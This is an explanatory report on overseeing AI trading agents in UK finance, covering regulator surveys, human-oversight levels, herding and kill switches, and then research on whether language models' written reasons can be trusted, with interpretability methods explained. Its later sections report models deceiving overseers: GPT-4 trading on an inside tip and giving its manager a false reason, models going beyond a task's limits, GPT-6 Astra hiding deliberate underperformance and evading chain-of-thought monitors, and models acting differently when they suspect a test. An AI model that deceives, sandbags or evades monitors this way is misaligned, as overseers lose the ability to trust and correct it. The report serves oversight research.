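With a limit of 10,000 shares, the order would have gone through, and the exchange's records would show only a sale of 8,000. An overseer would have to compare the article with the summary to find the fault. The first row also matters because old or false reports moved markets in 2008, 2013 and 2025, and a firm that keeps only the summary can't tell where its agent got the story.

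These records show where the error occurred, but not why the model left out the doubt. The agent's written reason might be "sold because the regulator halted sales", which matches the summary but is false. A model can also write a reason that had no influence on its rating.

Rerunning the agent may not reproduce an earlier output, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and a supplier can withdraw an old version. The firm therefore has to save each output when the model produces it.

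*TradeTrap*, a set of stress tests published in December 2025, interfered with one part of a trading agent at a time, such as the information it received or its record of what it owned, then ran the agents on past US share prices. Small disturbances could lead an agent to concentrate its money in very few shares or take ever larger risks. The trades were simulated, and ordinary risk limits might have blocked some of them. But the tests show why those limits belong outside the agent, since an agent with a false record of its holdings can't reliably cap them.

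### How much authority firms give their agents

The most detailed recent figures on British firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. The percentages in the table come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm can appear in more than one row.

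| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% of these firms expected to use agents within the coming year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's news article *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

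The percentages count firms and don't measure how much money their agents handle. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be very small or very large. The respondents vary greatly in size, and the top ten accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Many firms already use conventional automation to make trading decisions, so the figures also don't mean that people make most of them. *AI in Trading* (2026) makes this point. It was published by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members include trading firms. Based on discussions with members, the review found that AI mostly supplied parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasts of prices and volumes. FMSB did not believe that anyone was using generative AI, the kind that writes text, directly in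 trading. In professional markets, the next step in delegation would therefore often be to replace an ordinary program with a language model. The new program could read the news, but the firm's engineers could no longer read its rules as they could with the old one.

### How well firms understand their systems

The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that only 34% of firms claimed a complete understanding of the AI they used. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms said they relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers, as Lewis Silkin reports. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

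Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, so the gap in understanding affects much of their most important AI. A contract can entitle a firm to compensation if a supplier's model fails, but it won't help a risk officer find out why the agent tried to sell 8,000 shares. The 77% figure also calls for some caution because firms assessed themselves. An engineer may know exactly how the firm trained a model but be unable to explain one of its outputs.

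Many firms doubt that such explanations are achievable. FMSB expects attempts to explain the internal workings of complex models to reach practical limits, and wants more focus on monitoring what the models produce. It also favours independent controls between the model and the market, such as limits on price and order size. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 made a similar argument, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

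The Norvane example supports the case for replacing explanation with monitoring, because the limit stopped the order although nobody knew why the model had made its mistake. But only around half the firms in the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. Legal 500 describes these as controls on data risk, so the figures may leave out the monitoring that trading desks do. Even so, firms that want to rely on monitoring instead of explanation ought to be able to show that they do it.

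They would also have to decide which outputs to watch. A program can easily check the size of an order, but checking a summary requires reading the original article, as the broadcasters' journalists did for their study. If an agent changed "is considering" to "has halted", a firm that monitors only orders would notice when the mistake produced an unusually large sale, but it could miss the same error many times if the resulting orders stayed within the limits.

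### Four levels of human involvement

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit on 25 May 2026 to help its members supervise AI. The toolkit is not binding and covers both older machine learning and agents, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, supervisors can assess a system by its complexity, the harm it could cause and how closely people oversee it. IOSCO distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which would apply to the Norvane agent as follows.

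- Human-in-control: the agent recommends selling, and a trader uses or ignores the advice.
- Human-in-the-loop: the agent prepares the order and sends it only if the trader approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the agent sends the order unless the trader objects.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the agent sends the order without involving anyone.

The two middle levels differ in what the agent does when the trader is away from the desk. It waits at the in-the-loop level and sells at the on-the-loop level. After an on-the-loop sale, nobody can tell whether the trader agreed or was away unless the firm also records whether anyone looked at the order.

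A fast agent can propose orders faster than a trader can check them. If it proposes 600 orders an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, every hour of trading requires five hours of checking. The trader has to slow the agent down or approve most orders unread. IOSCO recognises that people may rely too much on AI and may be unable to supervise some processes adequately. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that a human can realistically be in the loop for everything agents do.

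The four levels are still useful terms, but an inspector has to ask exactly what the person approves. Suppose a trader approves a strategy and a budget of £1 million on Monday, and the agent then chooses every order for a week. The firm could call this human-in-the-loop because the trader approved the strategy, or human-out-of-the-loop because nobody saw the orders.

### When agents make the same mistake

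Breeden worries that agents may respond in similar ways to the same trigger and so make market swings worse. Suppose 100 firms use agents that each have a 10% chance of misreading the Norvane story and wrongly selling. If the errors are independent, about ten agents will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do so is less than one in a million. If all the agents use the same model and make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will sell at once. Each agent's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a firm that tested only its own agent would not detect the added risk.

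Real agents fall between these extremes because firms give them different instructions and data. But firms share suppliers, and Lewis Silkin notes that the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of reported relationships in the 2026 survey.

The Bank is studying the problem with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. In their Project Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The researchers want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

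Earlier experiments give some reason for optimism. In 2025 two economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed other traders less than people do, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the crowd. But this finding concerns imitation, and agents that never see one another's trades can still sell together if they misread an article in the same way.

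### A switch for the whole market

Firms must already be able to stop their own trading algorithms. Breeden raises the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggests exploring this in the simulations, but does not say when a switch would operate or who would control it.

Those details would decide whether it worked. If officials had to prove that a faulty model was responsible before they stopped trading, they would probably act too late. Investigators took months to produce their account of the Flash Crash, and others still disputed it. If trading stopped automatically when prices fell by a set amount, officials would not need to find the cause first. The halt would also give people time to read the Norvane article for themselves.

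A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build. The exchange or regulator would need to know which orders came from agents, and today's labels identify a firm's algorithm but not the type of model behind it. Stopping the agents would also remove any that were buying. In 2010 prices fell further when dealers' programs shut themselves down, and a market that depended on AI agents could run short of buyers in the same way.

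Breeden also suggests that agents' objectives could include public policy aims. An agent might, for example, accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a collapse. A firm that adopted such an objective alone would bear the lost profit while rivals sold first, so a regulator would probably have to require it of all firms.

### Who is the agent acting for?

A customer's agent may use the customer's own account, which can make it hard for a bank or broker to tell whether the customer or the agent sent an instruction. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers it unresolved who should be liable when an automated transaction goes wrong. Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

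The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework that covers agents' identity and authority, according to Legal 500. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views, suggests more specific controls. Authorities could require people to register digital wallets that agents control, cap the number or value of an agent's transactions, flag unusual activity for review, and prepare to cut off agents in high-risk situations. They could relax the controls if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated.

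If a customer authorises an agent to sell up to 5,000 Norvane shares this week, a broker who can see that authorisation can refuse an order for 8,000. If the agent sells 5,000 because it misread the news, the record shows that it had permission but not why it sold. Proof of permission may still help settle who bears the loss.

To explain an agent's trade, an investigator would need a log of what the agent read and wrote. Several companies may each hold part of that log. The broker has the order, the company that built the agent may have the article and the summary, and the model's supplier knows which version was running. Identity rules would make it easier to find these companies, but someone would still have to require them to keep compatible records and hand them over.

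Legal 500 reports that the FCA also intends its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. The blocked Norvane order might be a near-miss. The firm lost no money, so it would have little reason to tell anyone, but other firms that use the same model could learn from it. The usefulness of the reports would depend on what counts as significant, because if firms had to report every blocked order, the useful cases would be hard to find.

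### Do agents need new rules?

FMSB sees no clear need for a separate set of AI rules. Existing rules on models and algorithmic trading apply regardless of the technology used, and they hold people responsible for what their machines do. Most participants in the Bank's meetings also saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the powers he had. In a joint statement that month, the FCA and three other British regulators said that an organisation is no less responsible because its agent is autonomous. In a November speech, Jonathan Hall stressed governance and accountability but didn't call for new regulation. Legal 500 describes Rathi's remarks, the joint statement and Hall's speech.

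In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the description and pointed to its tests and simulations. In July Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director who had reviewed the effects of AI on consumer finance, told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

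Breeden's view falls between these positions. She argues that the existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, CNA interpreted this as a signal that the Bank wanted AI-specific rules. That goes a little further than the speech, in which Breeden raises the question but doesn't propose a rule.

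Existing rules are strongest when one firm's agent does something wrong. The firm must have limits, tests and a responsible manager, and it cannot defend itself by blaming the model. The argument made by FMSB's members is sound in this case, though they have a reason to prefer the existing rules because they would have to pay for any new ones.

Rules for individual firms are much weaker when 100 firms each comply and their agents all sell together. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's committee sees the same possibility, with harm arising even when every agent works as intended. FMSB treats interaction between autonomous AI systems as a longer-term matter that is not yet a reality in markets, which was a reasonable description of practice in February 2026. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to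 control, both singly and in groups. Market-wide rules also take years to write, so the case for starting on them doesn't depend on many firms already letting language models trade.

### When supervisors use agents

Supervisors may delegate some of their own work too. Mills told the Financial Times that regulators would have to adopt AI to detect risks as fast as the industry was changing, and called this an "arms race". The FCA is investing in its own AI, partly to fight financial crime. Breeden imagines agents that combine many kinds of data to suggest how a crisis might develop, perhaps using a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system.

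A supervisor's agent can make the same mistakes as a firm's. For example, the FCA might have an agent review the Norvane trade using the firm's log, which contains the article, the summary and the reason "sold because the regulator halted sales". If that agent is built on the same model as the firm's, it may misread the article in the same way and find nothing wrong. An agent built on a different model, or a person who reads the article, would be a better check.

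British law gives a firm some protection if a mistake by the regulator's agent leads to a penalty. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must give written reasons when it proposes to fine a firm, and the firm can take the case to a tribunal. An official would have to defend those reasons with evidence beyond the agent's flag.

An agent's decisions to pass over firms are harder to oversee. If it reviews 1,000 firms and selects 20 for closer attention, a supervisor can examine those 20 and overrule the agent on any of them. In IOSCO's terms, a human is in control. But the agent has also set aside the other 980, and none of those firms will complain or ask for an explanation. The FCA could have staff examine a random sample of the 980, which would show how often the agent misses something, even if nobody can explain why.

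## Whether a language model's reasons can be read, 2023 onwards

A supervisor who reviews an AI agent's trade will often find a written reason in the log. The language model behind the agent produced that reason the way it produces all text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. If someone asks why the agent made a sale, the model generates a plausible answer. Nothing in this process guarantees that the answer matches the calculation that led to the sale.

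Many models also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a reason written afterwards, because the model takes them as input and they can shape the answer. But most of the calculation happens in numbers that never become words, so a fact can influence the answer without appearing in the text. A chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful, as a post-hoc explanation can.

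### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily compare a model's written reasoning with the process behind it, so they ask the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

A trading firm could run the same test on its own agent. Suppose the agent rates 100 news stories, then rates them again with a note saying that a senior trader expects prices to fall. If 40 ratings drop and the agent's reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 60 stories don't count, because the reasoning needn't mention a note that didn't change the rating. The firm should also rerun the stories without the note, since some ratings will change by chance.

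In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers. They mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

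Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion. This should worry trading firms, whose agents may read many opinions from managers and analysts.

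A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short answer may just leave it out. Either way, a firm that saves only the final answer loses much of the evidence.

Models from the best-known suppliers have done poorly too. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models gave the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

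The test has weaknesses. When Young scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a deeper objection in July 2026, that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For example, the senior trader's note might make an agent look harder for bad news, find some and sell because of it. The agent's steps would then be accurate, though they wouldn't mention the note. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

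Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether share A is riskier than share B, and also yes when asked whether B is riskier than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments was probably not the reason for its answer. Models that write long chains of thought did better on this kind of test but still failed some of the time.

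### A trader with an inside tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Management pressed it for better results and told it that trading on inside information was forbidden. A colleague then passed on a secret tip about a merger. In most runs GPT-4 bought the shares, and although nobody had instructed it to lie, it usually told its manager that it had acted for some other reason, such as market trends.

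The researchers designed the pressure, so the simulation shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often a deployed agent would behave this way. A model built in 2026 may also not behave as GPT-4 did. Claudia Biancotti and co-authors (2024) had a range of models play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money, and the models differed widely in how often they misused it.

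GPT-4 often discussed the tip openly in its private reasoning. A manager who read only the agent's report would have been misled, but one who read the reasoning could have stopped the trade. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern outside finance when it gave a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, simulated computer security tasks with a limited scope. Astra often recognised the limits in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Clearer instructions about scope made this much rarer.

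### Useful but fragile

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, while accepting that some will escape notice. They argue that monitoring can work even if the reasoning isn't perfectly faithful, because a model that has to work through a long task in writing will often leave some sign of trouble. Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI (2025) tested this on models that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

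Baker and co-authors also found that developers can ruin this source of evidence by penalising a model for writing about cheating. The model they tested learned to cheat without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile for this sort of reason, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

More text doesn't always help the monitor. In one simulation, AISI had the newer GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when AISI added the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have contained excuses that the monitor accepted, or the two related models may make the same mistakes. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning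 only with OpenAI's own models, so AISI couldn't compare the result with that of another company's monitor.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to change how they reasoned when instructed to. This looked reassuring, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to hide something in it.

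Six months later, OpenAI released Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given the models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning. For reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express. Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that its reasoning was being watched, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning.

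OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from the monitors and sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks, mostly in tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall, and OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. Astra therefore appears to behave better than Sol, although it is harder to monitor. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

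Models may also behave differently when they infer that a task may be a test. According to Exame, OpenAI found in a November study that six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions it examined. If a trading agent is tried out in a simulated market, as some have proposed, it may therefore recognise the simulation and follow the rules only there.

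OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing any steps, and how well it can control the steps it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the steps they wrote. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, though it calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

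A smaller model that writes long chains of thought is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes short ones, and can sometimes match its performance, but it uses more computing power and so costs more to run. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes data through the same layers several times before producing each word. This allows more calculation that is never written out. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

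GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters, but grants that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions. That conclusion goes too far for trading agents, because many of their likely faults, such as misreading a headline, are mistakes that the model has no reason to hide.

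Training might also reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative and rewarded them when their reasoning carried more information about their own output. Monitoring improved in every case. But a reason can predict an action without having caused it. The stated reason "The regulator halted sales" would predict a sale well even if the agent had sold because of an inside tip.

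### Splitting activity into features

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. They can't read these numbers one by one, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each concept is therefore stored as a pattern across many numbers.

Suppose a model has to represent three subjects with only two numbers. It could use (1, 0) for a merger, (−0.5, 0.87) for a lawsuit and (−0.5, −0.87) for a regulator. Someone who saw only that the first number was −0.5 couldn't tell the lawsuit from the regulator.

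A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that turns this crowded list into a longer one in which most entries are zero. For the tiny model, it would produce three numbers, one per subject, and the lawsuit would become (0, 1, 0). Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature. If x is the model's list of numbers, the autoencoder calculates

a = ReLU(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Va + b

Here a is the list of features, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training sets W, V and b to minimise

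‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|aᵢ|

The first part measures the error in the copy, and the second penalises active features. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes them easier to read but makes the copy worse. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses a stricter version that keeps only a fixed number of features, those with the highest values, and sets the rest to zero.

An autoencoder's copy of a model's internal activity always loses some information. In 2024 OpenAI passed GPT-4's internal activity through an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features couldn't explain what GPT-4 had been doing with the lost information.

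### One forecast taken apart

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a small Google model as it read financial news. They used an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features, many of them about topics like cooking and sport. To find the relevant ones, they had a language model write sample texts on 46 economic topics and recorded which features responded. This gave them 7,278 labelled features, or 5.6% of the total.

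They checked the labels by "steering", which means strengthening chosen features while the model works. Each time, they asked the model to name three finance or economics concepts. When they strengthened the features labelled "derivatives", it produced words such as "option" and "straddle".

The model then read newspaper articles and predicted whether each would raise or lower economic quantities such as employment or interest rates. Chen and colleagues measured its leaning as

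leaning = log(probability of "increase" ÷ probability of "decrease")

and calculated each feature's contribution as its strength multiplied by the leaning's sensitivity to it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, so the leaning is log 2, or 0.69. A feature with a strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes 0.2. Without it, the leaning would be about 0.49, and "increase" would be about 1.6 times as likely as "decrease" instead of twice as likely. This is an approximation, since the sensitivity can change as the feature does.

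The model made a badly wrong forecast for the 2008 financial crisis, predicting that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise. When it was asked about a housing crisis, its explanation was that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills and so push up the rate. This is backwards, because heavy buying raises the price of a bill and lowers its rate. The explanation also left out the central bank, which cuts rates in a crisis.

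Chen and colleagues strengthened the feature most closely tied to "quantitative easing", a way for central banks to support the economy by buying bonds. The model then predicted a fall and mentioned the central bank's response. Strengthening the feature by the same amount for every article and month removed the error for 2008 and brought the forecasts close to those of professional forecasters. This is good evidence that the feature can alter the forecast, but it doesn't prove that weakness in the feature caused the original mistake, since changing a different feature might have had the same effect.

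They also asked the model which topics had mattered to its forecasts, then compared its answers with the measured contributions. The answers matched the measurements in part, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant for four of the fourteen quantities. This tests a model's reasons more directly than planting a hint does, though the measurements rely on labels and approximations that may also be wrong.

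Another of their experiments suggests that a firm that tells its agent to "be careful" may change more than the agent's caution. They offered the model two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. When they told it to be increasingly risk-averse, it eventually chose the $7 million project, and features for unrelated topics also changed. When they instead strengthened a single feature for caution, it kept choosing the $12 million project.

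### From features to a graph

Contributions show which features affected an answer. An attribution graph also shows how one feature led to another. To make one, researchers build a more readable replica of the model out of features, record which features are active for one input, and draw an arrow wherever one feature strengthens or weakens another. Then they keep only the most influential paths to the output.

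Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic published many such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The graph for this answer ran from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this change should have had little effect.

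The same work contains a clear case of a false explanation. Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing and its actual method from practice.

Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the model's calculation. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a news article is many times longer.

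### Recommenders

Like language models, ranking systems such as X's are hard to interpret because they represent readers and posts as lists of learned numbers. LIME and SHAP can help explain an individual recommendation, but *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that such methods typically don't reveal what the numbers mean.

Sparse autoencoders might give engineers something like the controls that Facebook's engineers lost when a learned model replaced their formula. *Opening the Black Box* uses a sparse autoencoder to find and reduce popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. An engineer who has found features that track popularity can turn them down and see what the system recommends instead.

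*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) describes a useful check on whether the features capture what the recommender does. Researchers replace part of the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's copy and measure how much worse its predictions of the next item become. If a recommender puts the right item in its top ten for 30% of users, and for 27% after the replacement, the features have missed something that accounted for a tenth of its successes. (These figures are invented.)

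Films and products have known attributes, such as categories, so a feature's label is easier to check in a recommender than in a language model. But most users react to very few of the available items, and *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that researchers had developed the method mainly for transformers, while many recommenders have other designs. Published work of this kind concerns research models and doesn't yet explain why a large platform's live feed favours angry posts.

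### When a perfect result is an error

Financial models offer a clear example of how interpretability research can go wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on about 21 years of data on large US companies. In an earlier version of the work, the autoencoder's features had identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

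The features had recovered answers that the researchers had effectively supplied, because some of the model's inputs were also used to define the three kinds of market, and an extra part of its training had taught it to name them. With both faults removed and separate labels for the test, the score fell to 0.398. A simple statistical model using the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from a network with random weights scored 0.364.

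Either fault alone would have left the score at about 0.40 or below, so checking for one fault at a time could have missed the problem. The original findings had also passed the usual checks. Only a small set of features, which tracked outside measures of financial stress, held up. Roy and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the correction. A firm told that its trading model "understands" market conditions should ask for the same comparison with an untrained network.

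Other results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues used company news to predict share returns, once with a language model's raw internal numbers and once with labelled features derived from them. The strategy based on labelled features had a ratio of return to risk of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for the raw numbers. Using only the 50 most useful features still gave 3.84. The interpretable version performed no worse here, contrary to the claim that interpretability typically reduces performance by 15 to 30%. However, the trades were simulated on past news, so these high figures are weak evidence of what a real fund would earn.

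### Who could use these methods now

The main obstacle for most overseers is lack of access. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs need a model's internal numbers, which the leading suppliers don't give to customers. These suppliers also often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

| Method | Access it needs | Who could use it today | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted hints | Permission to rerun the model, and its written reasoning | A firm's risk staff, outside researchers | Hours or days for a batch of tests |
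| Reading the chain of thought | The full text, preferably with the actions | Developers, and firms that run open models | Seconds, using a second model |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal numbers and labelled features | Developers, and firms or researchers with open models | Probably seconds per article once the labels exist |
| Attribution graphs | Internal numbers, a replica of the model and specialists | Developers and a few expert groups | Hours for a short prompt |

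None of these methods could examine orders that a program sends in microseconds. Only reading the chain of thought looks practical for checking many live decisions by an agent that reads news, and it requires paying for a second model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use and describes the computing cost as significant. A fund that makes a few large trades a day could afford this more easily than one that makes thousands.

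A firm's choice of model therefore determines much of what its risk officer can learn. With an open model, she could save the full reasoning, look for features linked to a bad forecast and test whether changing them corrects it, though the model might be less capable than the best closed ones. With a closed model, she can still plant hints, or delete one sentence from an article and see whether the agent's rating changes. These tests cost little and, unlike a supplier's general tests, use the firm's own instructions.

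On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving more access to four outside experts, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that will analyse its models' internals. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether the reasoning behind attempts to undermine OpenAI would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

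These agreements concern the safety of the models in general, so they won't give a financial regulator an explanation of a particular trade. A regulator could instead require firms to run hint tests on their own agents and keep the full chain of thought where the supplier provides it. Readers can't demand tests of the model that selects their feed, but the European Commission could ask a very large platform for tests on the live model. The Commission would need specialists to interpret the results.
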